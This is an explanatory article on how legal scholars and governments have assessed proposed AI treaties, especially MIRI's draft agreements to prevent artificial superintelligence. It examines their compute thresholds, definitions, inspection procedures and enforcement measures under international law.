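# How legal scholars and governments have judged proposed AI treaties

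## The published drafts and the people who have assessed them

An AI treaty is an agreement between states that limits or supervises artificial intelligence under international law. Researchers, think tanks and campaign groups began publishing drafts of such treaties in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, and states have drafted their own texts on human rights and on weapons. The private drafts address frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which may come later and would be far more capable than humans across cognitive tasks.

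Most of the proposals give similar reasons for international rather than national action. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review that ends with its own treaty proposal, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) cite the global supply chain for AI chips, which no single government can monitor, and harms that would cross borders. A state that regulates alone also has reason to fear a rival that does not. Most of the drafts set a threshold for the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model and impose duties or bans on anything above it. Computation serves as the measure because more of it tends to produce a more capable model, and because chips are easier to find and count than ideas.

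International lawyers and governments have said a lot about the idea of an AI treaty but very little about the wording of any particular draft. It is up to the lawyers to judge whether a draft would hold up as law, and up to governments to decide whether it becomes law.

### How a text becomes a treaty

The rules come from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement on how states make, interpret and end treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law. International organisations can also conclude treaties, under parallel rules, but companies, institutes and private citizens cannot.

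A text usually starts with a state, a group of states or a committee they have set up. Delegates then negotiate it, often line by line. Burges Salmon, a law firm that commented on the Council of Europe's AI convention during the negotiations, described a document in two colours, with black for passages that negotiators considered agreed and red for those still open. Once no passages remain open, the negotiators adopt the text by consensus or by a vote.

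Signature comes next. A state that signs subject to ratification must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify, but it does not yet owe the treaty's main duties. Ratification is the formal act by which the state agrees to be bound, normally after its parliament or another domestic body has approved. The state hands its instrument of ratification to a depositary, the office that keeps the treaty's records. The treaty binds the states that have ratified it only once enough states have done so for it to enter into force.

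A treaty's closing clauses set how many ratifications it needs to enter into force. The Council of Europe convention needs five, three of them from the Council's own members, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), the earliest private draft with a full set of closing clauses, requires only two. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification, with the UN Secretary-General as depositary. This threshold is so low that any two states could bring the treaty into force between themselves without the United States or China. It would not bind either of those countries, because a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented.

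Anyone can write a draft treaty, complete with a signature block, but it has no legal standing until a state takes it up. Even a state's sponsorship does not guarantee that other states will adopt the text. In 1997 Costa Rica sent the UN a model convention against nuclear weapons written by a group of lawyers, scientists and disarmament campaigners, and the UN circulated it as an official document. Twenty years later, states adopted a ban with a different text.

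### The private drafts

Miotti and Wasil's draft and Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC) both date from 2023. In 2024 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a discussion paper by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues. In 2025 the Existential Risk Observatory published Scholefield and colleagues' proposal for a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The Observatory had proposed the idea in *Time* the year before, as Otto Barten recounts in *New AI safety treaty paper out*.

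The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), published two drafts in the autumn of 2025. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), is longer.

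| Draft | Author and date | Central duty | Proposed institution | State of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence | Miotti and Wasil, November 2023 | Ban AI development above a compute threshold | An international agency, left to later negotiation | Full text, 14 articles |
| TAISC | Bilge, 2023 | Keep large training runs for one joint laboratory and ban the largest outright | International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission; Joint AI Safety Laboratory | Blueprint in treaty style |
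| Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges | Cass-Beggs and colleagues, 2024 | Agree aims first, then restrict AI by level of risk in a protocol | Conference of the Parties; further bodies under the protocol | Outline only |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Scholefield and colleagues, 2025 | Audit models above a threshold and pause any that pose unacceptable risk | Network of national AI safety institutes | List of provisions |
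| Tentative draft treaty | MIRI, on the *If Anyone Builds It* site, autumn 2025 | Neither build ASI nor let anyone in one's jurisdiction build it | International Superintelligence Agency | Full articles, annexes unfinished |
| Longer draft agreement | Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | The same, through a coalition that the United States and China lead | Two-member Executive Council; Coalition Technical Body | Full text, 15 articles, in an appendix |

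Miotti and Wasil's text looks the most like an ordinary UN treaty. It provides for a yearly review conference in Geneva, where the parties would reconsider the thresholds, and makes six language versions equally authentic. The parties would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means under the UN Charter. But the sixth article only commits them to negotiate over an agency for monitoring and enforcement, so a state that ratified would be accepting a ban before knowing who would enforce it.

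Bilge's blueprint names its institutions, including a joint laboratory. According to Scholefield and colleagues, only that laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could train models above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The CIGI paper proposes a similar arrangement without numerical limits. It sorts AI systems into four tiers of risk. Systems in the lowest tier need no international rules, and those in the second need a licence. Those in the third could exist only inside an international laboratory, and those in the fourth could not exist anywhere until there are adequate safety measures. Scholefield and colleagues expressly decline to make any such exception for an international research body. A joint laboratory might remove the pressure to race, but it might also just relocate the dangerous work.

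A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims and procedures and leaves the detailed duties to later agreements, called protocols. Cass-Beggs and colleagues favour this approach for its speed, since states could sign the general part early and put off whatever divides them. They list nine possible protocols and would start with one on public safety, which might come with a council, a scientific commission, an agency, the laboratory and a mechanism for settling disputes. They call their recommendations preliminary and name writing a model convention among the next steps, so there is little treaty wording for lawyers to assess.

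The Conditional AI Safety Treaty also contains little treaty language, but its provisions are fairly concrete. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models, would set and revise the compute threshold. Developers above it would face audits of their models, security and management. If an institute found a model's risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty would not strictly need a new world agency, although the paper accepts that inspections by an international body might arouse less suspicion. According to the paper, the parties would need to include the United States and China.

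MIRI's two drafts share a purpose and many of the same measures, such as compute limits, chip registers and restrictions on research, but they differ over who governs. The tentative draft borrows from the UN. Every party has one vote in a conference, and the permanent members of the Security Council hold five of the fifteen seats on an executive council, which makes most decisions by majority. In the longer agreement, the council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts by consensus, so either can block the other. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement because it reflects where power over AI lies. Other states might disagree, since they would be joining an agreement whose rules two governments control.

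The tentative draft is offered as an illustration for experts to rework. Its authors write, "We are not policymakers and we are not well-versed in international law," and say that many of its numerical limits should be treated "only as guesses". They include the numbers in the articles to make the draft feel concrete, but concede that a real treaty might well leave them to annexes or side agreements. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. MIRI's *Summary* sets out a slower route to the agreement, which begins with a joint US-Chinese commitment not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

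### Who has assessed them

As of December 2026, no international lawyer appears to have published an article-by-article review of any of these six texts. The existing assessments are less detailed and vary from draft to draft.

The review by Scholefield and colleagues comes closest to a comparative assessment. It covers the compute cap, TAISC and the CIGI outline, alongside proposals that never took treaty form, and compares where each would set its thresholds, what it would require above them and what kind of agreement it would create. These are policy questions, and the review does not assess whether a given clause is precise enough to bind a state or how it would fit with a state's existing treaties. The reviewers are also rival drafters, who use the comparison to build their own proposal.

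In announcing that proposal, Barten thanked Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, who both write on international law and AI, for their insights. Barten added that their views do not necessarily match the paper's, so the acknowledgment is not an endorsement. The announcement does not include their comments on the proposal.

In July 2026, Scher and colleagues published their case for MIRI's proposed agreement in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference, an AI safety meeting. That version is sixteen pages long and omits the appendices, including the one that contains the agreement's fifteen articles.

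Academic lawyers have mostly written about the general idea of an AI treaty. For example, Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Beatrice Walton urge their profession to take up the regulation of AI urgently in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026). Villalobos and Maas, in work that Scholefield and colleagues summarise, warn that a string of single-issue treaties could fragment the law, and they prefer a framework convention. They say the convention should list its protocols at the outset, with a timetable for negotiating them, and should set up its verification machinery and an institution to run it from the start. Although this advice is general, it conflicts with the outline from the think tank CIGI, which lists protocols but suggests leaving most new institutions until later so that states can agree quickly.

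Other legal scholars have proposed their own designs. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published a day later, they propose constraints that outsiders could verify and audit. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that AI agreements in general are weak because states may find the necessary monitoring unpalatable, and because states or their AI agents may exploit loopholes. It proposes building agents that refuse instructions that would breach a designated treaty. Legal scholars have also written a draft on a related subject, the Munich Draft for a Convention on AI, Data and Human Rights. All this work is useful for judging the private drafts, but readers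 have to apply the arguments to those drafts themselves, and an objection to AI treaties in general may not apply to a particular one.

People have argued about the provisions of specific drafts largely in internet forums. In the comments on *New report*, a LessWrong post about MIRI's draft agreement, one complaint is that the text has no plan for ending the halt it imposes. A defender answers that it creates a governing body, which could loosen the rules once developers offer credible evidence of safety, and that anything more specific would be make-believe. Exchanges like this one address the contents of the draft, but they are no substitute for a legal opinion, and nobody in them speaks for a state.

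Governments assess proposed treaties, and only their assessment can turn a draft into law. They tend to give it in speeches and in general terms. In September 2026, leaders at the UN called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, responded for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. He welcomed their calls for pacing, coordination and capacity-building and said that the situation needed practical solutions. Leaders who call for pacing are supporting the idea of restraint, which is far from assessing the individual articles of a draft treaty.

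The UN Secretary-General can press states to negotiate a treaty but cannot ratify it for them. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) recall in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that António Guterres, who is stepping down after a decade in the post, has repeatedly warned that AI must stay under human control. Under Miotti and Wasil's proposed treaty, the Secretary-General would receive ratifications and notices of withdrawal.

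Lawyers have paid more attention to the Council of Europe convention, which states negotiated, than to private drafts. The law firm Burges Salmon analysed the convention's clauses before the negotiations had finished. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a later research report from the Global Public Policy Institute, weighs the convention's flexible, principles-based design against exemptions that will probably limit its effect. Lawyers have an obvious reason to read a text that may soon bind their governments and clients, but no such reason to read a private draft, so private drafters who admit to knowing little international law have not received the review they asked for.

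## Whether the definitions and limits are clear enough to bind states

A treaty duty can guide a government only if the government can tell in advance whether an act would breach it. The private drafts define forbidden work by what an AI system could do, how much computation went into training it, or whether a public body judges it too risky. MIRI's two drafts use both capability and a computation limit. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty also starts from a computation limit but leaves the final decision to AI safety institutes.

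### MIRI's Article II

Both MIRI drafts forbid the parties to develop ASI "by any means", so the scope of the ban depends largely on the definitions in Article II. The first defines AI as any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, or that takes actions in the physical, social or digital world. Scher and colleagues adapted this wording from a US bill on AI whistleblowers and concede that it may be too broad, because it does not clearly exclude spellcheckers. They worry more about a narrow definition, because a ban on machine learning alone might encourage developers to pursue superintelligence by some other technique.

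Article II then defines ASI as any AI so far above human cognitive performance that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, a chapter by a law professor in Singapore, describes superintelligence more conventionally, as surpassing human cognition in every domain, and Scher and colleagues use much the same description in their own introduction. Evaluators could check that version one domain at a time, although a system that lagged behind people at a single minor task would not meet it. MIRI's test could still cover such a system. But whether an AI could destroy humanity depends partly on its access to laboratories and accomplices, and on how well people could defend themselves, so the same software might meet the definition one year and not the next.

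The drafts reduce this difficulty by requiring parties to presume that AI development aims at ASI if it breaks the limits in Article IV without explicit authorisation from the treaty's technical body. An inspector then has to establish only the size of the training run and the lack of permission. The article on protective actions, which range up to military strikes, applies to activities "aimed at" developing ASI. An unauthorised run over the limit would be presumed to have that aim even if the developer was building a weather model. The text leaves open whether a state could rebut the presumption with evidence of a harmless purpose.

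The longer draft sets three limits:

- The Strict Threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP, and the parties must ban any training run above it.
- The limit for post-training is 10²³ FLOP. Post-training means further training of an existing model, and it includes all training of models that predate the agreement.
- The Monitored Threshold is 10²² FLOP. A run above it needs an advance report and written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

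The tentative draft on the *If Anyone Builds It* site uses the same numbers. Both texts count the total operations or the equivalent number in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot lower the total by switching to less precise arithmetic.

Other definitions are looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that an agreement built on a compute threshold must specify which chips states have to track. MIRI's definition of an AI chip leaves the details to an annex and adds that the term "may" include hardware designed for other purposes. Article II also defines the methods used to create frontier models without defining a frontier model. The wording of the duties varies too. The tentative draft provides that each party "shall not" develop ASI, the usual wording for a binding duty. The longer draft mostly uses the present tense ("does not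 develop") but keeps "shall" for some duties, such as reporting training runs. A state that wanted to avoid a duty could argue that the difference was deliberate.

### The Conditional Treaty's trigger

The Conditional Treaty's computation threshold triggers audits instead of a ban. Scholefield and colleagues leave the number to the safety institutes, which could also add measures other than computation. The duty to pause depends on "unacceptable risk", a term that covers loss of control, other malfunctions and malicious use.

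This approach lets an official look at the actual model, so a large but harmless one can pass. But a state would ratify without knowing where the limit was. The provisions also contain two standards of proof. Developers must convince the institutes that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, and development must pause once an institute determines that it does. The provisions do not settle whether development may continue while an institute that has run its tests remains unsure.

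Institutes would often be unsure whether a model is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues describe the evaluation of AI models as an immature science and cite the UK institute's statement that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon.

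One possible remedy is to state the acceptable risk as a number, as the US nuclear regulator does with its goal of less than one chance in 10,000 per year of damage to a reactor's core. The institutes could require developers to argue that a model stays below a set level of risk. That would make the standard clearer on paper, but AI has no comparable operating record from which to estimate the risk. Institutes may also be able to run their most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own country, so American and Chinese officials could each apply "unacceptable" in good faith and reach different results. The paper says institutes would need to recognise one another's findings, but its list of provisions includes no procedure for resolving disagreements.

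### How international law would settle a disputed term

According to the legal commentary *Article 31 General rule of interpretation*, no legal text is so perfect that its meaning never raises a doubt. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* therefore includes rules for reading treaties. Under the general rule in Article 31, which Villiger (2009) sets out in *Commentary on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, states must read a treaty in good faith and give its terms their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble and annexes. States also take account of any later agreement between the parties about what the text means, and of their consistent practice in applying it.

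If the meaning is still ambiguous, or the result is plainly absurd, Article 32 of the Vienna Convention allows interpreters to consult other material, such as negotiating records. The United States has never ratified the Convention, but this would matter little here. The law firm Aceris Law explains that the rules on interpretation are customary international law, which also binds states outside the Convention.

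These rules can resolve some gaps in MIRI's text, but they may not settle whether to count training runs together. Suppose a party further trains an old model in ten separate runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP each. Each run is below the post-training limit of 10²³, but they total 9 × 10²³. Neither Article II nor Article IV has a rule for adding runs together. The ordinary meaning of "run" suggests counting each one separately, while the agreement's purpose, which the preamble describes as preventing the creation of ASI, suggests adding them up. A tribunal could defend either answer. Inspectors could refuse approval because each run is above the Monitored Threshold, but a refusal would not clarify what the limit means. Negotiators could easily solve the problem by adding one sentence on cumulative computation.

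The definition of ASI is harder to repair. Its words have an ordinary meaning, but hardly any evidence short of the catastrophe itself could prove that a system had met the definition. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training by capability, but that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before training it. Testing the finished model might come too late. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who co-wrote the draft with three others, warns that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, it is prohibitively difficult to verify that its owner has deleted every copy. Computation therefore has to stand in for capability, and most of the disputes a tribunal could decide would be about the numerical limits.

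### What the numbers do to one model

A common estimate of the computation used in training is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Parameters are the adjustable values inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text from which it learns. The factor of six arises because the model performs about two operations per parameter to process each token, and the training software performs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the sum is:

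6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is 6.3 times MIRI's Strict Threshold and close to the scale of some well-known models from 2024 and 2025. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. To comply with the ban, the developer of a 70-billion-parameter model would have to stop training after about 2.4 trillion tokens.

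Training the model without special permission after the agreement entered into force would be illegal, and the parties would presume that the run aimed at ASI. If the developer had finished training before then, people could keep using the model, and the agreement would limit only further training. By MIRI's count, between 50 and 100 models were already above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025.

Suppose that better methods produce an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, or 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The table applies several limits to both versions. The figures for the other proposals and the EU's AI Act come from the review by Scholefield and colleagues. Exceeding the EU figure triggers extra duties for the developer but not a ban.

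| Text | Limit in FLOP | Original run, 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Equally capable model, 6.3 × 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | Above the limit | Above the limit |
| TAISC | 10²³ outside the joint laboratory; 2.5 × 10²⁵ for everyone | Joint laboratory only | Joint laboratory only |
| MIRI's drafts | 10²⁴ for the ban; 10²² for monitoring | Banned and presumed to aim at ASI | Open to approval, with monitoring |
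| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Below the limit | Below the limit |

Under MIRI's text, the tenfold gain in efficiency would turn a presumed attempt at superintelligence into a run that inspectors could approve, although the model would be no less capable. To preserve the presumption, the technical body would have to lower the Strict Threshold below 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, which would produce a tenfold gain in about two years. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year, and the highest would produce the same gain in less than seven months. The agreement's restrictions on research into more efficient training should slow the decline once in force, but they could not undo earlier progress.

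The longer draft has a second safeguard. Runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, so if the gain came from a new algorithm, inspectors would have to refuse the run until the technical body had listed the algorithm, regardless of the Strict Threshold. The tentative draft has no such list, and it treats 30 days of silence from its agency as approval unless the agency gives notice that it needs longer. Both safeguards apply only above 10²² FLOP. After a gain of more than 630 times, which would take nearly six years at the slow rate and about 19 months at the fast one, a developer could train the example model without telling anyone.

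The starting numbers are also a matter of judgment. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold spread. According to a footnote to the tentative draft's *Article II*, its limit on unmonitored groups of chips is twice the level described in the accompanying book as clearly safe. A partly arbitrary number can still be clear as law, as speed limits are, but a state could fairly object that nobody had derived the number from a known danger.

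### Harmless work above the line, dangerous work below it

A compute threshold measures the size of a training run, not its purpose, so MIRI's ban would cover a very large medical model as well as a general-purpose one. To address this, the longer draft would let the technical body authorise exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, subject to a veto by either the United States or China. This would spare some harmless projects, but their developers would depend on a discretionary decision, which is less predictable than a rule.

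Thresholds can also miss dangerous work, which is a more serious fault. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold regimes, including the EU's, and finds that all of them attach duties to training and none to inference (running a finished model). A developer can often improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer or by sampling many attempts. In the paper's example, a capability that would normally need 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ with enough computation during inference. MIRI's text would allow a training run of exactly 10²⁴ FLOP with approval, because it bans only runs above that figure.

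Pistillo and Villalobos, whose work *Beyond Training* summarises, list inference as one of four ways round a training threshold. The others are fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components from other models and expanding an existing model. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that would be less than 6.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is below MIRI's post-training limit. The inspectors would still have to approve any such run above 10²² FLOP, so the text partly addresses fine-tuning. It does less about inference, because it lets people keep running existing models.

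The same paper quotes the machine learning researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted" because the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Scholefield and colleagues use the threshold as a first filter, so a badly chosen number would lead to some wasted audits and some missed models. Her objection is more serious for MIRI's drafts, which use the threshold to define what is illegal. Barnett acknowledges that dangerous gains from inference might force governments to monitor inference too. He adds that such gains may require large groups of chips, which the agreement would already place under supervision.

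### Whether the drafters' replies meet the objections

The presumption about ASI deals well with the difficulty of proving a capability, but only for training runs above the limits. A state that built ASI with a training run below the limits would breach Article I, but the presumption would not apply, so its accusers would have to prove what the system could do. The presumption also does not apply to breaches of the separate ban on dangerous research, because it refers only to the training limits in Article IV.

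Scher and colleagues defend numerical limits by pointing to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. They argue that a number prevents the disputes that descriptive language would cause. The precedent shows that states will accept a clear numerical cap on a dangerous technology. It is less helpful for judging how a cap on computation would age, because a fixed amount of computation produces a more capable model each year, while the energy of a 150-kiloton explosion stays the same.

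The drafts let a technical body change thresholds that become outdated. In an emergency, its director-general could change a threshold immediately for 30 days. After that, the longer draft requires approval from the Executive Council, where the United States and China each have a veto, so either could restore a limit that had become too high. The tentative draft makes that harder by letting a majority of its fifteen-member council decide after 24 hours without consensus. Speed could be important because Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, think that thresholds might need revision every couple of months.

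Revision of this kind is compatible with legal clarity, because a new number is as precise as the old one, provided that states receive notice of it. But a state could have to halt a training run that was lawful when it began, and the drafts have no transitional rule for this. Updating the numbers also doesn't clarify terms that were vague from the start, such as "materially advance toward ASI" in Article I.

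David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risks who followed the pandemic treaty negotiations closely, offered a more general reply in March 2026. He argued that governments do not need exact terms before they begin to negotiate an AI treaty, because strong terms tend to follow once states share a clear goal. His main example is nuclear weapons, where governments broadly agreed that they wanted to avoid nuclear war and then worked out separate treaties on testing, proliferation and arsenals over several decades. He thinks the pandemic treaty, by contrast, contains almost no firm commitments because governments never agreed on what it was for. An AI treaty could, in his view, have the clear goal that nobody builds ASI until people are sure it is safe. He expects that if developers found ways round the rules, governments would tell them to stop and then update the rules.

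Manheim's argument against refusing to negotiate is strong, but it is not a defence of the wording in any existing draft, and he did not intend it as one. When a reader mentioned MIRI's text, Manheim replied that such proposals would not determine the content of a future treaty.

His own history also includes a case where a shared goal was not enough. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a plan to prevent the production and use of nuclear weapons. They disagreed about how to do this, and more than twenty years passed before states concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI treaty could meet the same difficulty, because states would have to define the words "ASI" and "safe" in the shared goal.

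The argument does not resolve a lawyer's concern that the signed text may be vague. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, a shared goal helps a reader choose between possible meanings of a term, but it cannot create a limit that the parties never wrote. If a developer found a way round the rules and governments updated them afterwards, the workaround would have been lawful at the time. The parties could instead agree that the original rule had covered it, and that agreement would carry weight under Article 31. But they would need the consent of the developer's own state, which would have the most to lose by agreeing.

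## Whether the drafts could be enforced

Of the private drafts, MIRI's two set out most fully what happens when a party breaks the rules. A hypothetical breach shows how the longer draft would work.

Suppose a party, Country A, lets a company begin a training run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the Strict Threshold, in a data centre A has never declared. The building holds 10,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip the draft uses as its unit of computing capacity. At half their rated speed, the chips would finish the run in about 12 days.

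Country A has broken at least two articles. Article IV requires it to prevent such runs, and Article V requires it to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s within 120 days of entry into force. A could not escape responsibility by blaming the company. Under general international law, a state is responsible for its own organs and for private actors that it instructs, directs or controls, as Albader (2023) explains in a discussion of weapons that malfunction. Under MIRI's text, no one would need to prove that A instructed, directed or controlled the company, because A's failure to prevent the run is itself the breach.

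The legal researcher Figueroa (2025) argues in *The Drawbacks of International Law in Governing Artificial Intelligence* that international law leaves enforcement to states and overlooks the power of large technology companies, which often have more resources than the countries where they operate. He therefore calls the enforcement of international AI governance "mostly aspirational". This is a serious problem for a small state that hosts a foreign company's data centre, but less so for the United States and China, where most frontier training takes place and the government could shut a data centre down.

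### Finding and inspecting the data centre

General international law gives no state a right to inspect buildings in another. The Dutch security think tank HCSS (2025) counts sovereignty and non-intervention among the basic obligations of states that develop or use military AI. Foreign inspectors who entered a state without its consent would violate its sovereignty, so their right to enter has to come from that consent, which the state gives when it ratifies the treaty.

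The draft relies mainly on the parties' own intelligence services to find undeclared sites. Parties may use satellites and other remote sensing, and they promise not to interfere with one another's systems. They also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100s, so A's building is near the limit of what they could find without help.

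Suppose an employee reports the run to another party, Country C. Under Article XI, C can demand an explanation. A must acknowledge the demand within 36 hours and provide the explanation within five days. Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days. If C is not satisfied with the answer, it can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection, and A must admit the inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's call. Even if the Council decided at once, six days would have passed and the run would be half finished. C could save time by going straight to the Council, because Article X requires only credible information.

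The voting rule is a bigger obstacle than the deadlines. The Council's founding members, the United States and China, must both approve a challenge inspection, and the draft sets no time limit for their decision. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council's members vote within 12 hours to stop it. MIRI's draft therefore uses the same name for its inspections but makes them much easier to block. Even when inspections are hard to block, though, states may not request them. No state requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the chemical weapons treaty, perhaps because a formal accusation harms diplomatic relations whatever the voting rule.

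### Deciding whether there was a breach

If the inspectors confirm the report, the Executive Council can find A in violation. It may then require extra monitoring, make A give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include military strikes. All these decisions need consensus.

Country A has no court to appeal to. The draft does not mention one, and the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if they have consented, in a treaty, by a general declaration or for the particular case. Neither the United States nor China has a general declaration in force. Negotiators could add a clause accepting the court's jurisdiction, which would give smaller parties some protection from a Council that two governments control, but it would do little to stop a training run. In 2022 the court took 18 days from Ukraine's application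 to order Russia to suspend its invasion. That is quick for a court but longer than Country A's run would take, and Russia ignored the order.

The procedure fails if the accused party is the United States or China, because either could block the inspection, the finding and any penalty. To compensate, Scher and colleagues would have each country run its own verification effort, and the treaty's technical body would pass on everything it learns. Each government would then judge the other's compliance and decide how to respond. This approach has a respectable precedent in the main American-Soviet nuclear treaties, which also left verification largely to the two sides. Its weakness is that the obvious remedy for cheating is to leave the treaty. The United States withdrew from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, citing Russian violations, and the limits on both sides lapsed.

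MIRI's tentative draft avoids the double veto because its council can decide most matters by majority. That is better for enforcement, but it might make the United States and China less willing to join.

### Remedies against a party

If the Council is deadlocked, the parties can still rely on general international law. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allows states to respond to a material breach, meaning a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. A training run at five times the limit would surely qualify. The other parties could unanimously agree to suspend or end the treaty. A single party could also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changed the position of every party, as breaches of disarmament treaties usually do.

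This remedy works well for a trade agreement, where a state that loses a benefit can withhold one in return. It could be disastrous for a ban on superintelligence, because a party that suspended the ban would be free to build superintelligence itself. Article 60 also allows partial suspension, so the parties could keep the ban and withdraw only A's benefits, such as the presumption that they will approve chip sales to it. The Convention's ordinary procedure then gives A at least three months to object, except in cases of special urgency.

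Countermeasures are faster. A state takes these normally unlawful acts, such as freezing another government's assets, to make a lawbreaker comply. According to articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, countermeasures must be proportionate and must not involve force. A cyber operation that paused A's training run without damaging anything might meet those conditions, but one that wrecked the chips could count as a use of force.

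Article XII of MIRI's draft goes well beyond this. Any party may sabotage a project, seize its chips or destroy them by military means if there is credible evidence that a state or anyone else is working towards ASI in breach of the agreement's limits. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, the party should first try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It does not need permission from the Executive Council, which reviews the action afterwards. Because the Council works by consensus, the United States or China could block any criticism of its own strike.

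The legal case for using Article XII against A would rest on A's consent. States may invite foreign forces onto their territory, and some have agreed to intervention in advance. The African Union's founding act lets the Union intervene in a member state in response to war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. But the Union's assembly must decide to intervene, whereas MIRI's draft would let one state judge the evidence and attack.

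Lawyers disagree about whether consent given in an old treaty is still valid if the government objects when it is attacked. Country A could cite Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, which makes a treaty void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot contract out of it. The prohibition of aggression is the standard example. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, A's Charter rights and duties would also prevail over a conflicting agreement. The parties to MIRI's draft would give up some of their right to self-defence by promising not to treat a proper Protective Action as a justification for using force. A tribunal might well refuse to enforce that promise.

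### States that never joined

Suppose Country B, which never ratified, permits an identical run. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, the treaty does not bind B, and Article 35 would require B's written consent to any obligation under it. B has therefore not breached the treaty, and measures that would be lawful against A may be unlawful against B.

| Measure | Against a party in breach | Against a state that never joined |
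|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell AI chips | Lawful under the treaty's own controls | Lawful unless a trade agreement requires the sale, and many have a security exception |
| Freezing government assets | Possible as a countermeasure | Hard to justify unless B has broken some other rule or the Security Council approves |
| Cyber sabotage short of force | Possible as a countermeasure | Probably unlawful, though a state might plead an emergency |
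| Airstrike on a data centre | Security Council approval, self-defence or, arguably, consent in advance | Security Council approval or self-defence |

Refusing to trade with non-parties is the safest option, and MIRI's draft makes denial the default for sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to them. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer also restricted trade with states outside it, which gave them a reason to join. MIRI's draft also rewards states that join by letting them own large groups of AI chips under supervision.

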